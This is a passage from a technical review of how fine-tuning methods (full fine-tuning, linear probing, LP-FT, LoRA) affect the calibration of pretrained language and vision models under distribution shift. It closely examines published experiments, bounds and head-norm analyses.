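To see where inputs from different sources ended up, they plotted RoBERTa's feature vectors with t-SNE, a method that arranges long vectors as points on a plane and tries to keep close neighbours close. They did this before and after fine-tuning on the Quora question pairs. Fine-tuning spread inputs from the same source further apart, but it made different sources much harder to tell apart. Their interpretation is that fine-tuning squeezes all text into a simpler region of feature space, and that the model then treats tweets and Wikipedia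 passages with the confidence it learned on Quora. (Simplicity bias, a network's tendency to rely on the easiest cue that fits the labels, is a related but separate explanation.)

In the linear model, feature distortion causes errors on unfamiliar inputs because their features stay where they are while those of the training inputs move. He and colleagues instead attribute overconfidence to the features of unfamiliar inputs moving in among those of the training inputs. Both could happen in one network, since the features of different inputs may move by different amounts, but the measurements come from different models and tasks.

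Merging the features of different sources also isn't harmful in itself. Whether a pair of texts comes from Quora or Twitter doesn't affect whether the two mean the same thing, so a good classifier might well discard that information. Oh and colleagues note that some methods for handling distribution shift deliberately train features that look alike across sources. If the classifier were equally accurate on tweet pairs and Quora pairs with the same features, the calibration learned on one would carry over to the other. Merging spoils calibration only when the classifier is less accurate on the unfamiliar source at the same point in feature space, and the plots do not show accuracy. They also cover only a sample of inputs, and t-SNE can exaggerate or hide the distances between groups.

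The same plots show that a model can separate unfamiliar text from familiar text in its features and still have poor confidence on it. He and colleagues trained some models on classification and on filling in hidden words at the same time, to keep them close to the pretrained model. For the hidden-word task, one version, JL-D, used text from the classification datasets, and another, JL-P, used Wikipedia text. Wikipedia passages were easy to tell apart from the other text in JL-D's features, yet JL-D's confidence on them was less reasonable than JL-P's. Evidently, a separation lowers confidence only if the head uses it. JL-P had an advantage on this test, though, because its hidden-word training used text from the same Wikipedia collection.

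Experiments that change the training method are stronger evidence than plots. Besides the two joint methods, He and colleagues tested a penalty on the distance between the current and pretrained weights, and Mixout, which randomly swaps weights back to their pretrained values during training. The table gives ECE in percent on the three unfamiliar datasets, averaged over five runs.

| Method | MNLI | Twitter | HellaSWAG |
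|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 4.1 | 10.1 | 8.8 |
| Penalty on distance from pretrained weights | 0.9 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| Mixout | 1.1 | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| JL-D | 1.3 | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| JL-P | 1.2 | 1.3 | 5.2 |

Every method lowered ECE on every dataset, and JL-P was about as accurate as full fine-tuning on Twitter (86.5% versus 86.2%). This supports the view that staying close to the pretrained model helps calibration, but it doesn't establish that the features are the reason. He et al. searched for good settings for the four alternatives on each task but ran full fine-tuning with a library's default settings. Their joint training objective also penalizes the length of each example's feature vector, which can shrink the logits and so reduce overconfidence directly. JL-P also differs from JL-D in that it learned to match the pretrained model's probabilities for the hidden words instead of the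 words themselves. The penalty on weight distance, the plainest test of the idea, lowered ECE on HellaSWAG by only 0.6 points, about one standard deviation between runs.

However, they also observed that hiding half of the words in a passage moved the pretrained RoBERTa's features far from those of the intact passage, while its guesses at the hidden words remained fairly well calibrated. A model can therefore stay well calibrated when its features change a lot, at least if its head was trained to handle the change.

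### A bound on calibration error under shift

Oh and colleagues connect features to calibration with a theorem about calibration error itself. For a classifier $h$ with two classes, it states that, with high probability,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{ood}}(h) \;\le\; \hat\varepsilon_{\text{id}}(h) + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}(\tilde\Sigma_{\text{id}})} + \Delta + (\text{a term that shrinks with more data})$$

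Here $\varepsilon(h)$ is the mean squared gap between the probability from $h$ and the probability from an ideally calibrated predictor. The hat marks a measurement on in-distribution data. $\Delta$ is the smallest combined error that any single predictor of the same type could achieve on both kinds of data. There are $d$ features, and $\tilde\Sigma_{\text{id}}$ is their covariance matrix on in-distribution data after each feature is rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Its smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\min}$, is the variance along the direction in which the rescaled features vary least.

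If two features almost always rise and fall together in the fine-tuning data, we can't tell from that data how much each should count, and many different predictors fit equally well. On sketches, the two features may not vary together, and those predictors then disagree. As the correlation between two features rises from 0 to 0.9, $\sigma_{\min}$ falls from 1 to 0.1 and the bound's middle term grows from 2 to 20. If fine-tuning makes features more redundant, which would fit the merging that He and colleagues describe, the bound gets looser.

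However, the bound is too loose to give any quantitative information. The variances of the rescaled features average 1, so the smallest singular value can't exceed 1, and the middle term is at least $d$. For a network with 500 features, the bound would be at least 500. The left-hand side can't exceed 1, because it is the mean square of a difference between two probabilities. The inequality would therefore hold for any classifier, however badly calibrated.

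The theorem's assumptions also fit a fine-tuned CLIP model poorly. The classifier's probability must be a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. A linear head's logits have this form, but the probabilities lose it after the softmax. Every pair of features must follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The proof also assumes that calibration error is larger out-of-distribution than in-distribution, which is much of what needs explaining. The singular-value term comes from a result by Dong and Ma on extrapolation to new data. According to *Engression* (2023), a paper on extrapolation in regression, that result requires that no individual input's distribution shifts substantially. The theorem of Oh and colleagues does not list this condition, and moving from photographs to sketches may break it.

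The proof also applies the triangle inequality to squared differences, which do not satisfy it. For predictions of 0, 0.5 and 1, the squared difference between the outer two is 1, but the squared differences between neighbouring predictions add up to only 0.5. Larger constants in the bound would fix this but make it even looser.

Even when the numerical value of a bound is not useful, the bound can still identify the quantities that matter. Oh and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 1,000 Gaussian features, some of which shifted or shrank in the out-of-distribution set. They trained 111 small networks with varying strengths of two penalties, one to enlarge the smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\min}$, and one to improve calibration. Across these networks, the average of in-distribution ECE and $1/\sigma_{\min}$ correlated strongly with ECE under shift. The best networks trained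 without either penalty had an ECE under shift of 24.8%. This fell to 17.8% with the singular-value penalty alone, 17.2% with the calibration penalty alone, and 16.0% with both.

These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. Averaging the two quantities before computing the correlation hides which one matters. The reported singular values range from 2.1 to 6.6, which is impossible for the matrix in the theorem, so the matrix must have been scaled differently in the experiment. When Oh and colleagues added the singular-value penalty to ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP, ECE under shift fell by only 1.4 points, to 20.5%.

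In-distribution calibration error, the other quantity in the bound, is also an unreliable guide to calibration on unfamiliar data. In Desai and Durrett's experiments, label smoothing worsened calibration on the in-distribution dataset, SWAG, but greatly improved it on the unfamiliar HellaSWAG.

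## Does linear probing first keep a model calibrated?

In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, LP-FT changed the features far less than full fine-tuning did and was the most accurate method on average. If changes to the features cause poor calibration, LP-FT should also produce a better-calibrated model than full fine-tuning. Two studies tested this, and the results varied with the task and the pretrained network.

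### Three methods on three tasks

*A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, by Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, compares linear probing, full fine-tuning and LP-FT on three image tasks, with the same data and shifts that Kumar and colleagues used. The shifts are from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 and to STL, which has sharper photographs of nearly the same classes, from DomainNet sketches to other kinds of picture, and from Living-17 animals to other varieties of the same animals.

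All the main results come from ResNet-50 networks. For CIFAR-10 and Living-17, the network was pretrained with MoCo-V2 on ImageNet images without their labels. For DomainNet, it was CLIP's image encoder. Trivedi and colleagues searched for the best training settings and averaged every result over three random seeds.

Their calibration measure is a relative of ECE. It squares the gap between confidence and accuracy before averaging, then takes the square root:

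$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\left(\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = c) - c\right)^2\right]}$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the RMS error is never smaller than ECE on the same groups. The model with gaps of 0.20 and 0 on two halves of a test set has an ECE of 0.10 and an RMS error of 0.14. The table gives one minus the RMS error, so a higher score means better calibration. Its last column shows how similar the features are before and after training, where 1 means no change.

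| Task | Method | Accuracy, familiar (%) | Accuracy, unfamiliar (%) | Calibration, familiar | Calibration, unfamiliar | Feature similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Linear probing | 91.4 | 81.9 | 0.959 | 0.870 | 1.00 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 95.4 | 87.5 | 0.967 | 0.923 | 0.68 |
| | LP-FT | 94.4 | 86.8 | 0.952 | 0.886 | 0.79 |
| DomainNet | Linear probing | 89.1 | 80.1 | 0.964 | 0.926 | 1.00 |
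| | Full fine-tuning | 76.1 | 45.2 | 0.837 | 0.638 | 0.61 |
| | LP-FT | 89.9 | 79.9 | 0.957 | 0.890 | 0.92 |
| Living-17 | Linear probing | 95.2 | 81.2 | 0.931 | 0.912 | 1.00 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 95.2 | 71.7 | 0.887 | 0.930 | 0.78 |
| | LP-FT | 96.4 | 82.6 | 0.978 | 0.874 | 0.99 |

Trivedi and colleagues ranked the methods on each task and averaged the ranks. LP-FT had the best average rank for accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data, but the worst for calibration under distribution shift, where full fine-tuning ranked best.

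Ranks don't show how far apart the methods are, though, and full fine-tuning did very badly on DomainNet. Averaging the scores instead reverses the result for full fine-tuning, which comes last at 0.83, behind linear probing at 0.90 and LP-FT at 0.88.

The DomainNet scores for unfamiliar data are also doubtful. An appendix table lists the same three numbers as scores on corrupted versions of the familiar sketches. For the unfamiliar images, it gives 0.901 for probing, 0.560 for full fine-tuning and 0.802 for LP-FT. The most likely explanation is that the main table reports the wrong column. The methods rank in the same order in both tables, but LP-FT scores ten points below the probe in the appendix, compared with four in the main table.

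### Accuracy and calibration on Living-17

The methods' rankings by accuracy and by calibration differ most clearly on Living-17, where one is the reverse of the other on unfamiliar animals. Linear probing and full fine-tuning are equally accurate on the familiar animals. On the unfamiliar ones, full fine-tuning is almost ten points less accurate than linear probing but has a slightly higher calibration score. LP-FT is the most accurate of the three and has the lowest calibration score.

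Part of the explanation may be that the score treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. The fully fine-tuned model's RMS error is 11.3 points on familiar animals but only 7 on unfamiliar ones, where its accuracy is more than 23 points lower. That would be strange for an overconfident model. Its accuracy on familiar animals is 95.2%, so its average confidence there can exceed its accuracy by at most 4.8 points. Overconfidence could still produce an RMS error of 11.3 if a small group of predictions were extremely overconfident and the rest almost perfectly calibrated, but underconfidence explains it more easily.

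If this model's average confidence were about 84% on familiar animals and 79% on unfamiliar ones, it would be underconfident by 11 points on the familiar animals and overconfident by 7 points on the unfamiliar ones, close to the errors observed. Its calibration would then be better under shift more because its accuracy fell towards its low confidence than because it was good at recognising unfamiliar animals.

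LP-FT shows the opposite pattern. Its calibration error rose from 2.2 points on familiar animals to 12.6 on unfamiliar ones, while its accuracy fell by about 14 points, as one would expect if its confidence hardly moved. On photographs of familiar animals with blur, noise and similar corruptions, its accuracy fell by 22 points but its calibration error was only 5.3 points, so its confidence must have fallen too. LP-FT had the worst calibration of the three methods on unfamiliar animals but the best on corrupted photographs (0.947, against 0.902 for full fine-tuning and 0.869 for probing).

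These are inferences, because the published scores don't include average confidence. The gap between full fine-tuning and linear probing on Living-17 is only 1.8 points, and it is reported without error bars. If the two methods swapped places on this task, linear probing would have the best average rank for calibration under shift.

### How much the features have to change

Trivedi and colleagues explain the differences between tasks by how much each one requires the pretrained features to change. They measure this change with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange the same inputs. On Living-17 and DomainNet, LP-FT did well while keeping CKA above 0.9. Living-17 is a subset of ImageNet, on which MoCo-V2 was pretrained, so the model's features already suited the task. On CIFAR-10 the features changed much more, and full fine-tuning did best on the calibration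 measures. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that LP-FT may fail to learn the complex features a task needs because it stays close to the probe.

This fits CIFAR-10 and DomainNet but not calibration on Living-17. There LP-FT barely changed the features (CKA similarity 0.99), yet its calibration under shift was almost four points worse than that of the probe it started from. Full fine-tuning changed the features far more and was the best calibrated. Something other than the amount of feature change must matter, and the head is an obvious candidate because it trains further in the second stage. CKA also doesn't detect a uniform rescaling of the features, which can change the logits and therefore the confidence.

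The idea that a task requires a certain amount of change is hard to test with three tasks. The similarity in the table depends on the training settings as well as on the task. On DomainNet, full fine-tuning used a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.0003, and the second stage of LP-FT used one a thousand times smaller. Trivedi and colleagues needed such small steps, along with frozen batch normalisation (layers that rescale features using averages over many images), to get acceptable results from LP-FT. Steps that small necessarily keep LP-FT close to a linear probe.

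Trivedi and colleagues' appendix also tests CIFAR-10 a second time, with a larger ResNet-101 pretrained with SimCLR. Here linear probing was best calibrated under shift, at 0.930, compared with 0.903 for LP-FT and 0.886 for full fine-tuning. This reverses the order of probing and full fine-tuning from the first test, so full fine-tuning isn't better calibrated on CIFAR-10 with every network. The table's columns don't quite match their headings, since it lists a feature similarity of 0.07 for the probe, whose features never change. However, the probe leads in every column that could plausibly hold a calibration score.

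### Simplicity bias

The other half of the explanation is simplicity bias, neural networks' preference for easy cues. To measure it, Trivedi and colleagues made domino-like images with a CIFAR-10 picture in one half and a handwritten digit in the other. The picture determined the label, but in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images, each class appeared with its own digit, such as 2 for "bird". A network could therefore score well by reading the digit and ignoring the picture.

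In the test, the pictures came from STL and the digits were random. The table shows the percent accuracy for each strength of the pairing during training.

| Method | 95% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 79.1 | 78.6 | 77.0 |
| LP-FT | 84.2 | 78.1 | 75.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 60.2 | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| Training from scratch | 18.2 | 12.0 | 10.6 |

When the digits still matched the pictures, the fully fine-tuned model scored about 98% or more, so it relied heavily on the digit. Linear probing stayed accurate because the frozen features describe both the picture and the digit. Fine-tuning from the probe helped when 5% of the training images had mismatched digits and pictures, but hurt slightly when almost none did.

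Simplicity bias could plausibly cause overconfidence. A model that has learned to rely on the digit should be nearly certain whenever the digit is clear, even if the digit is now random and the answer is wrong. But Trivedi and colleagues measured only accuracy on the dominoes. In their real tasks, full fine-tuning, the method most prone to simplicity bias, had the best calibration under shift on two out of three. The exception was DomainNet, where full fine-tuning reached high accuracy on the training sketches but much lower accuracy on new ones. Trivedi and colleagues suspect that it had learned shortcuts, so simplicity bias may explain the DomainNet result better than the other two.

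They also tried three ways to make the probe less reliant on easy cues before fine-tuning from it. Virtual adversarial training looks for the small change to a feature vector that most alters the predicted probabilities, and trains the head to resist it. Uncertainty-driven perturbation trains the head on feature vectors altered to make its predictions as uncertain as possible. A "soup" trains several sparse heads together and averages their weights. On the dominoes with random digits, all three beat ordinary LP-FT by at least two points.

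The gains in calibration on real tasks were inconsistent. On CIFAR-10, LP-FT's score under shift rose from 0.886 to between 0.918 and 0.924, about level with full fine-tuning, and its accuracy rose by roughly two points. On Living-17, the scores stayed within a point of the original 0.874. On DomainNet, they were 0.752, 0.799 and 0.825, compared with an LP-FT baseline of 0.802 in the appendix. The main text instead gives a baseline of 0.890, which seems to come from the wrong column and makes all three changes look harmful. Randomly altering the training images during the second stage raised the DomainNet score more, to between 0.844 and 0.860 with ordinary probes.

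### LP-FT on CLIP and ImageNet

Oh and colleagues also tested LP-FT in their ImageNet experiments, alongside the full fine-tuning already described. The table gives ECE in percent (lower is better) for two CLIP models.

| Test set | ViT-B/16, full fine-tuning | ViT-B/16, LP-FT | ResNet-50, full fine-tuning | ResNet-50, LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 8.8 | 5.1 | 9.8 | 10.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 14.7 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 17.6 |
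| ImageNet-R | 11.6 | 6.1 | 18.6 | 27.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 30.0 | 20.5 | 46.9 | 51.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 25.4 | 16.6 | 28.2 | 35.2 |
| ObjectNet | 27.5 | 21.2 | 30.2 | 32.0 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 21.9 | 14.7 | 28.0 | 32.7 |

On ViT-B/16, LP-FT lowered ECE on every test set and raised average accuracy under shift from 57.5% to 59.9%, but its average ECE was still about twice the zero-shot model's 7.4%. On ResNet-50, LP-FT raised ECE on every test set, by more than eight points on ImageNet-R, although accuracy under shift was almost the same for both methods (41.6% and 42.0%). The tables for the third model, ViT-L/14, contradict each other, so it is unclear which method did better there.

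Consistency across test sets offers limited reassurance, because all the figures in a column come from the same trained model and an unusual training run would shift them together. Another table by Oh and colleagues gives different accuracies for LP-FT on the same ViT-B/16: 70.5% on ImageNet-R instead of 72.8%, and 46.3% on ImageNet-A instead of 49.3%. The figures for full fine-tuning are identical in the two tables. LP-FT accuracy can evidently vary by two or three points between versions, and the less accurate version has no published ECE.

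LP-FT also differed from full fine-tuning in more than the order of training. It started from a random head instead of the caption-based one, trained that head alone for five passes over ImageNet, and then trained all the weights for five passes, compared with ten in full fine-tuning. The shorter second stage could by itself limit overconfidence, since confidence often rises as training continues. It can't be the whole explanation, because the same schedule made calibration worse on ResNet-50.

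The two studies make five comparisons between LP-FT and full fine-tuning on ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16. Under shift, LP-FT was better calibrated on DomainNet and on ImageNet with ViT-B/16, but worse on CIFAR-10, on Living-17 and on ImageNet with ResNet-50. Calibration therefore doesn't follow accuracy or feature distortion in any simple way, but too few networks were tested to show which circumstances favour LP-FT.

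Architecture alone can't explain the split, because both studies used CLIP's ResNet-50, and LP-FT was far better than full fine-tuning on DomainNet but worse on ImageNet. The training settings differed greatly. In the second stage of LP-FT, Oh and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00003, a hundred times the rate that Trivedi and colleagues used on DomainNet. For full fine-tuning, Oh and colleagues used a tenth of the DomainNet rate. Full fine-tuning got fewer than half of the unfamiliar images right on DomainNet, so much of LP-FT's lead there reflects how badly full fine-tuning did.

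Batch normalisation is another possible explanation. CLIP's ResNet-50 uses it, whereas ViT-B/16 uses a kind of normalisation that doesn't depend on averages over a batch. Trivedi and colleagues froze the batch-normalisation layers in the second stage. Oh and colleagues specify only the learning rates and numbers of passes for LP-FT, so it's unclear whether they did the same. If the layers adapted to ImageNet photographs, the model might extract worse features from sketches and paintings. This is a guess, and testing it would take an experiment that changes only whether those layers are frozen. The studies also differ in the number of classes, the amount of training data and the calibration measure, so the sizes of their calibration errors can't be compared directly.

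### Linear probing alone

Oh and colleagues did not test a plain linear probe, so the evidence for stopping after the probe comes from the three smaller tasks. That evidence is stronger than the ranking on calibration under shift suggests. The probe's RMS error on the unfamiliar test sets was 13 points or less on every task, whichever DomainNet figures are right, while full fine-tuning reached at least 36 points on DomainNet. The probe also had the best average rank for calibration on familiar data. But on CIFAR-10 its accuracy was four points lower than full fine-tuning's on familiar images and nearly six points lower on unfamiliar ones.

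Freezing the features does not guarantee good calibration. On CIFAR-10, the linear probe was the worst calibrated of the three methods under distribution shift, and its calibration error rose to 17 points on images with blur, noise and other common corruptions. Even with frozen features, the head can turn small differences between feature vectors into large logits.

The modified probes all use exactly the same features, so differences in their calibration come from the head. On CIFAR-10, without any fine-tuning, Trivedi and colleagues raised the probe's calibration score under shift from 0.870 to 0.928 with uncertainty-driven perturbation, 0.938 with virtual adversarial training and 0.936 with the soup. The last two methods removed at least half of the probe's calibration error under shift. Accuracy on the unfamiliar images rose by less than two points in each case. On the corrupted images,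 the probe's score rose from 0.830 to at least 0.911, while accuracy barely changed. Virtual adversarial training lowered the score on familiar images from 0.959 to 0.927.

Soups improved calibration under shift on CIFAR-10 but worsened it on Living-17. Averaging the weights of linear heads is the same as averaging their logits, which tends to lower confidence where the heads disagree. As Trivedi and colleagues averaged 5, 10 and then 20 heads, the calibration score under shift rose from 0.911 to 0.921 to 0.936 on CIFAR-10. On Living-17 it fell from 0.906 to 0.884 to 0.827, below the ordinary probe's 0.912. It also fell on familiar animals. The simplest explanation is that lower confidence helped the CIFAR-10 probe because it was overconfident, and harmed the Living-17 probe because it was already underconfident.

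## How do the classifier head and the size of the logits set confidence?

Trivedi and colleagues improved a probe's calibration on CIFAR-10 by changing only the head. The head has one column per class. The columns' directions largely determine which class gets the highest logit, while their lengths help set how far apart the logits are, and therefore how confident the model is.

### Why the logits keep growing

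Standard fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the logits grow, even on examples the model already gets right. To see why, multiply all the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of one input by a number $s$. If $y$ is the correct class and $p_k$ are the resulting probabilities, the loss and its slope are

$$\ell(s) = -s z_y + \log \sum_k e^{s z_k}, \qquad \ell'(s) = \sum_k p_k z_k - z_y$$

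The sum in the slope is an average of the logits, weighted by their probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest logit. If the correct class has the largest logit, the slope is therefore negative at every $s$, and increasing $s$ always lowers the loss, though by smaller and smaller amounts. With two classes, the loss is 0.127 when the correct class's logit is higher by 2, 0.018 when it is higher by 4, and 0.0003 when it is higher by 8.

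Training examples that the model gets wrong limit this growth, because larger logits raise the loss on them. Suppose there are two classes and the logits differ by the same amount on every training example. If the model gets 90% of the examples right, the loss is lowest at a difference of 2.2, which gives a confidence of 90%. At 99% right the best difference is 4.6, and at 100% there is no best difference, since a larger one always lowers the loss. Training therefore sets the logit scale much as temperature scaling would, but on the training set instead of held-out data.

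A large network can get nearly every training example right. If it then gets only 75% of new examples right, its confidence on them should also be about 75%, which with two classes means a logit difference of 1.1. A confidence of 99% would be 24 points too high. Accuracy on unfamiliar data is usually lower still, and the training loss contains no information about it.

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, show how this growth affects the head. They differentiate the loss $L$ with respect to the length of each class's column, $\|v_k\|$:

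$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \|v_k\|} = \sum_{i:\,y_i \neq k} p_{ik}\,\|\phi_i\| \cos\tau_{ki} \;-\; \sum_{i:\,y_i = k} (1 - p_{ik})\,\|\phi_i\| \cos\tau_{ki}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the feature vector of training example $i$, $\tau_{ki}$ is the angle between $\phi_i$ and the column for class $k$, and $p_{ik}$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$. Once each column points towards the examples of its own class and away from the rest, the expression is negative, so gradient descent lengthens the columns.

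After training ends, shrinking the head is the same operation as temperature scaling. Most heads also add a constant to each class's logit, the bias. With $V$ for the head's weights and $b$ for the bias,

$$\frac{f(x)}{T} = \frac{V}{T}\,\phi(x) + \frac{b}{T}$$

so dividing both the weights and the bias by $T$ divides every logit by $T$. The bias has to shrink too. Suppose the weights put class A 2 points ahead of class B and the bias puts it 1.5 points behind, so A wins by 0.5. Halving only the weights leaves A 0.5 behind, and the answer changes to B.

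### How a large head limits feature change

Resizing the head before fine-tuning isn't equivalent to temperature scaling, because it changes what the rest of the network learns. Tomihari and Sato analyse this with the neural tangent kernel, which treats a network's output as a linear function of small changes in its weights. After one pass over the training data with learning rate $\eta$, the logits and features of an input $x$ have changed by

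$$f(x) - f_0(x) = \eta \sum_i \big(P(x,x_i) + F(x,x_i)\big)\,\delta_i$$

$$\phi(x) - \phi_0(x) = \eta \sum_i J(x) J(x_i)^\top V_0^\top \delta_i$$

The kernel has two parts:

$$P(x,x_i) = \big(\phi_0(x)^\top \phi_0(x_i) + 1\big)\,I, \qquad F(x,x_i) = V_0\, J(x) J(x_i)^\top V_0^\top$$

The subscript 0 marks values at the start of fine-tuning, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The vector $\delta_i$ is the label for example $i$ (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others) minus the predicted probabilities. $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the features with respect to the weights below the head.

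$P$ depends only on the pretrained features, and linear probing uses only this part. $F$ comes from changes in the features and contains the head $V_0$ twice, whereas the formula for the feature change contains it once. Doubling the head's size therefore doubles the feature change in a step but quadruples the resulting logit change, so the features move only half as far for a given change in the logits.

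At a fixed learning rate, a larger head moves the features further in one step, so the formulas don't guarantee that the features end up closer to where they started. They stay closer only if the learning rate is lower, or if the larger logit changes soon make $\delta_i$ small. The experiments also used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each gradient, so the size of the head has little effect on how far the weights move per step. Still, when Tomihari and Sato multiplied the starting head by factors from 0.1 to 100, larger heads almost always went with smaller feature changes.

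The experiments used RoBERTa-base, and the head norm is the square root of the sum of the head's squared weights. One of the datasets was CommitmentBank, which has 225 training examples of judging whether a statement follows from a passage. On this dataset, the head norm was 0.95 at the start, 0.96 after full fine-tuning and 1.4 after training with LoRA. Linear probing raised it to 24.8, and it was still 24.8 after LP-FT. (An appendix to the preprint gives 33.5 for the probed head, so the exact value is uncertain.) $F$ was about 520 times as large with the probed head as with the random one, while squaring the ratio of the two head norms predicts about 680.

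### Why probing gives a large head

Tomihari and Sato offer two explanations for why the head's norm grows so much more in probing than in full fine-tuning. The first is that full fine-tuning can fit the training set perfectly, which ends the growth, while a linear head on frozen features usually can't, so the growth continues. This seems backwards. If a linear head can't separate the classes, the loss has a minimum at a finite head norm, and the norm can grow without limit only if the head can separate them. The second, more convincing explanation is that only the head can change in probing, so it alone has to produce large differences between logits.

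The training settings also limit how much the head can grow. On CommitmentBank, full fine-tuning took about 150 steps with Adam at a learning rate of 0.00005. Adam rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in one step, so each weight could move about 0.0075 in total. A three-class head on RoBERTa-base has 2,304 weights, and moving them all that far changes the head by a distance of only 0.36. The head could not have grown to 24.8, even if that would have lowered the loss. Tomihari and Sato fitted the probe separately by logistic regression, which had no such limit.

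They did add a penalty on large weights to the logistic regression and chose its strength by cross-validation. That strength partly determines how large the head's weights become. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of linear probes on satellite-image models, uses the penalty that gave the best accuracy and doesn't adjust it for calibration. The stated aim is for any miscalibration to reflect the encoder and the probe, not the choice of penalty. But the logit scale barely affects accuracy, so the penalty with the best accuracy can easily leave the logits too large or too small.

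### How long to train the probe

Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, study the other quantity in the formulas, $\delta_i$. They call its average length over the training set at the start of fine-tuning the initial energy. With two classes, an example contributes 0.71 if its correct answer has a probability of 0.5, and 0.14 if that probability is 0.9. Under some approximations, they prove that the average feature change is at most a constant times this energy. Training the probe for longer fits the training set better, which reduces the initial energy and therefore the upper bound on feature change.

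They argue that some change to the pretrained features is usually desirable, because the features are seldom ideal for the new task. When a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet was fine-tuned on STL, stopping the probe before it converged gave better validation accuracy than training it fully or skipping it. They also recommend label smoothing during probing, which keeps predictions from becoming certain and so preserves some energy.

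Ren and colleagues found that, after a moderately long probe, fine-tuning mostly lengthened the feature vectors without changing their directions much, which made the classes easier to separate. Longer feature vectors also enlarge the logits, so the probe length that is best for accuracy might increase overconfidence. Ren and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration, so they did not test this.

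Tomihari and Sato's results suggest that energy isn't the only thing that limits feature change. On RTE, a dataset of sentence pairs where the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other, the linear probe got only 57.7% of the test examples right, hardly better than guessing, so fine-tuning from that head must have started with plenty of energy. Yet LP-FT moved the features an average distance of only 4.7, compared with 21.6 for full fine-tuning at the same learning rate. The size of the head is a likely reason.

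### A calibration test on RTE

If large heads cause overconfidence, LP-FT should be much worse calibrated than full fine-tuning. Tomihari and Sato tested this on RTE, fitting a temperature on validation data. Accuracy and ECE are in percent.

| Method | Head norm | Feature change | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.8 | 21.6 | 74.7 | 21.2 | 5.1 |
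| LP-FT | 31.0 | 4.7 | 76.8 | 21.7 | 5.5 |
| LoRA | 1.2 | 10.6 | 72.9 | 11.9 | 6.2 |
| Linear probing, then LoRA | 31.0 | 4.6 | 74.1 | 18.1 | 5.7 |

The norm of the classifier head alone can't explain overconfidence. Tomihari and Sato found that temperature scaling helped LP-FT most, and concluded that its large head norm contributes to poor calibration. But scaling lowered ECE by 16.2 points for LP-FT and 16.0 for full fine-tuning, whose head norm was about 40 times smaller, and the two methods were equally miscalibrated before scaling.

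A small head can still produce large logits if the features move far enough. With a head norm of 0.78, moving the features by 21.6 can change the difference between two logits by as much as 24, and a difference of 4.6 is enough for 99% confidence. Full fine-tuning also separated the features of the two classes far more than LP-FT did. Tomihari and Sato measured this with Fisher's discriminant ratio, which compares the distance between classes with the spread within them. The ratio was 86 in the pretrained model, 157 after LP-FT and about 14,200 after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning apparently produced large logits mainly by changing the features, while LP-FT did so mainly by starting with a large head.

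RTE is also a poor dataset for telling these two methods apart, because neither could have been much more overconfident on it. Full fine-tuning got 74.7% of answers right, so its ECE would have been 25.3% if it had been completely certain of every answer. Its actual ECE was 21.2%, and LP-FT was even closer to its own limit of 23.2%.

The preprint has the same measurements for seven more tasks. On three of the eight, at least one method seems to have learned nothing. Every method scored exactly 63.46% on WSC (pronoun reference), and LoRA's accuracy on two other tasks was the same in every run and no better than always giving the same answer. The table averages ECE over the other five tasks: CommitmentBank, RTE, BoolQ (yes/no questions), WiC (word meanings) and CoLA (grammatical acceptability).

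| Method | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 18.3 | 7.0 |
| LP-FT | 20.0 | 7.6 |
| LoRA | 12.7 | 6.8 |
| Linear probing, then LoRA | 16.6 | 6.7 |

Here a large head does seem to harm calibration somewhat. Probing before LoRA raised ECE on all five tasks. LP-FT was worse calibrated than full fine-tuning on four of the five, most clearly on BoolQ, where its ECE was 18.9% against 13.6% at almost the same accuracy. After temperature scaling, the four methods' ECEs were within a point of one another on every task except CommitmentBank, so most of the difference between them on the other tasks was in the overall size of the logits. CommitmentBank had only 25 examples for fitting the temperature. Scaling barely helped there, and it raised LoRA's ECE from 12.9% to 16.2%.

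LoRA had the lowest ECE before scaling on each of the five tasks, although its head was slightly larger than full fine-tuning's. Tomihari and Sato's theory doesn't predict this advantage. They prove that, for the two-layer linear model, LoRA's kernel differs from full fine-tuning's mainly by a constant factor in $F$, so with suitable settings the two should train alike. This result holds with a probability of at least $1 - 4\exp(-(\epsilon^2 - \epsilon^3)r/4)$, where $r$ is the rank and $\epsilon$ the allowed relative error. The bound is negative for every $\epsilon$ when the rank is below 38, so it guarantees nothing for the experiments, which used rank 8. The measured kernels did have similar shapes, though on CommitmentBank LoRA's $F$ was about 600 times smaller at the start.

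All these ECE figures come from test data of the same kind as the training data. Tomihari and Sato trained RoBERTa on Amazon reviews and tested it on three other collections of opinions, but reported only its accuracy there. The probed head had a norm of 121, and LP-FT moved the features about a ninth as far as full fine-tuning did. But LP-FT's accuracy on the unfamiliar collections was about the same, differing by –0.2 to +1.3 points. Whether such a large head makes a model more overconfident on unfamiliar text remains untested.

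### Starting heads for CLIP

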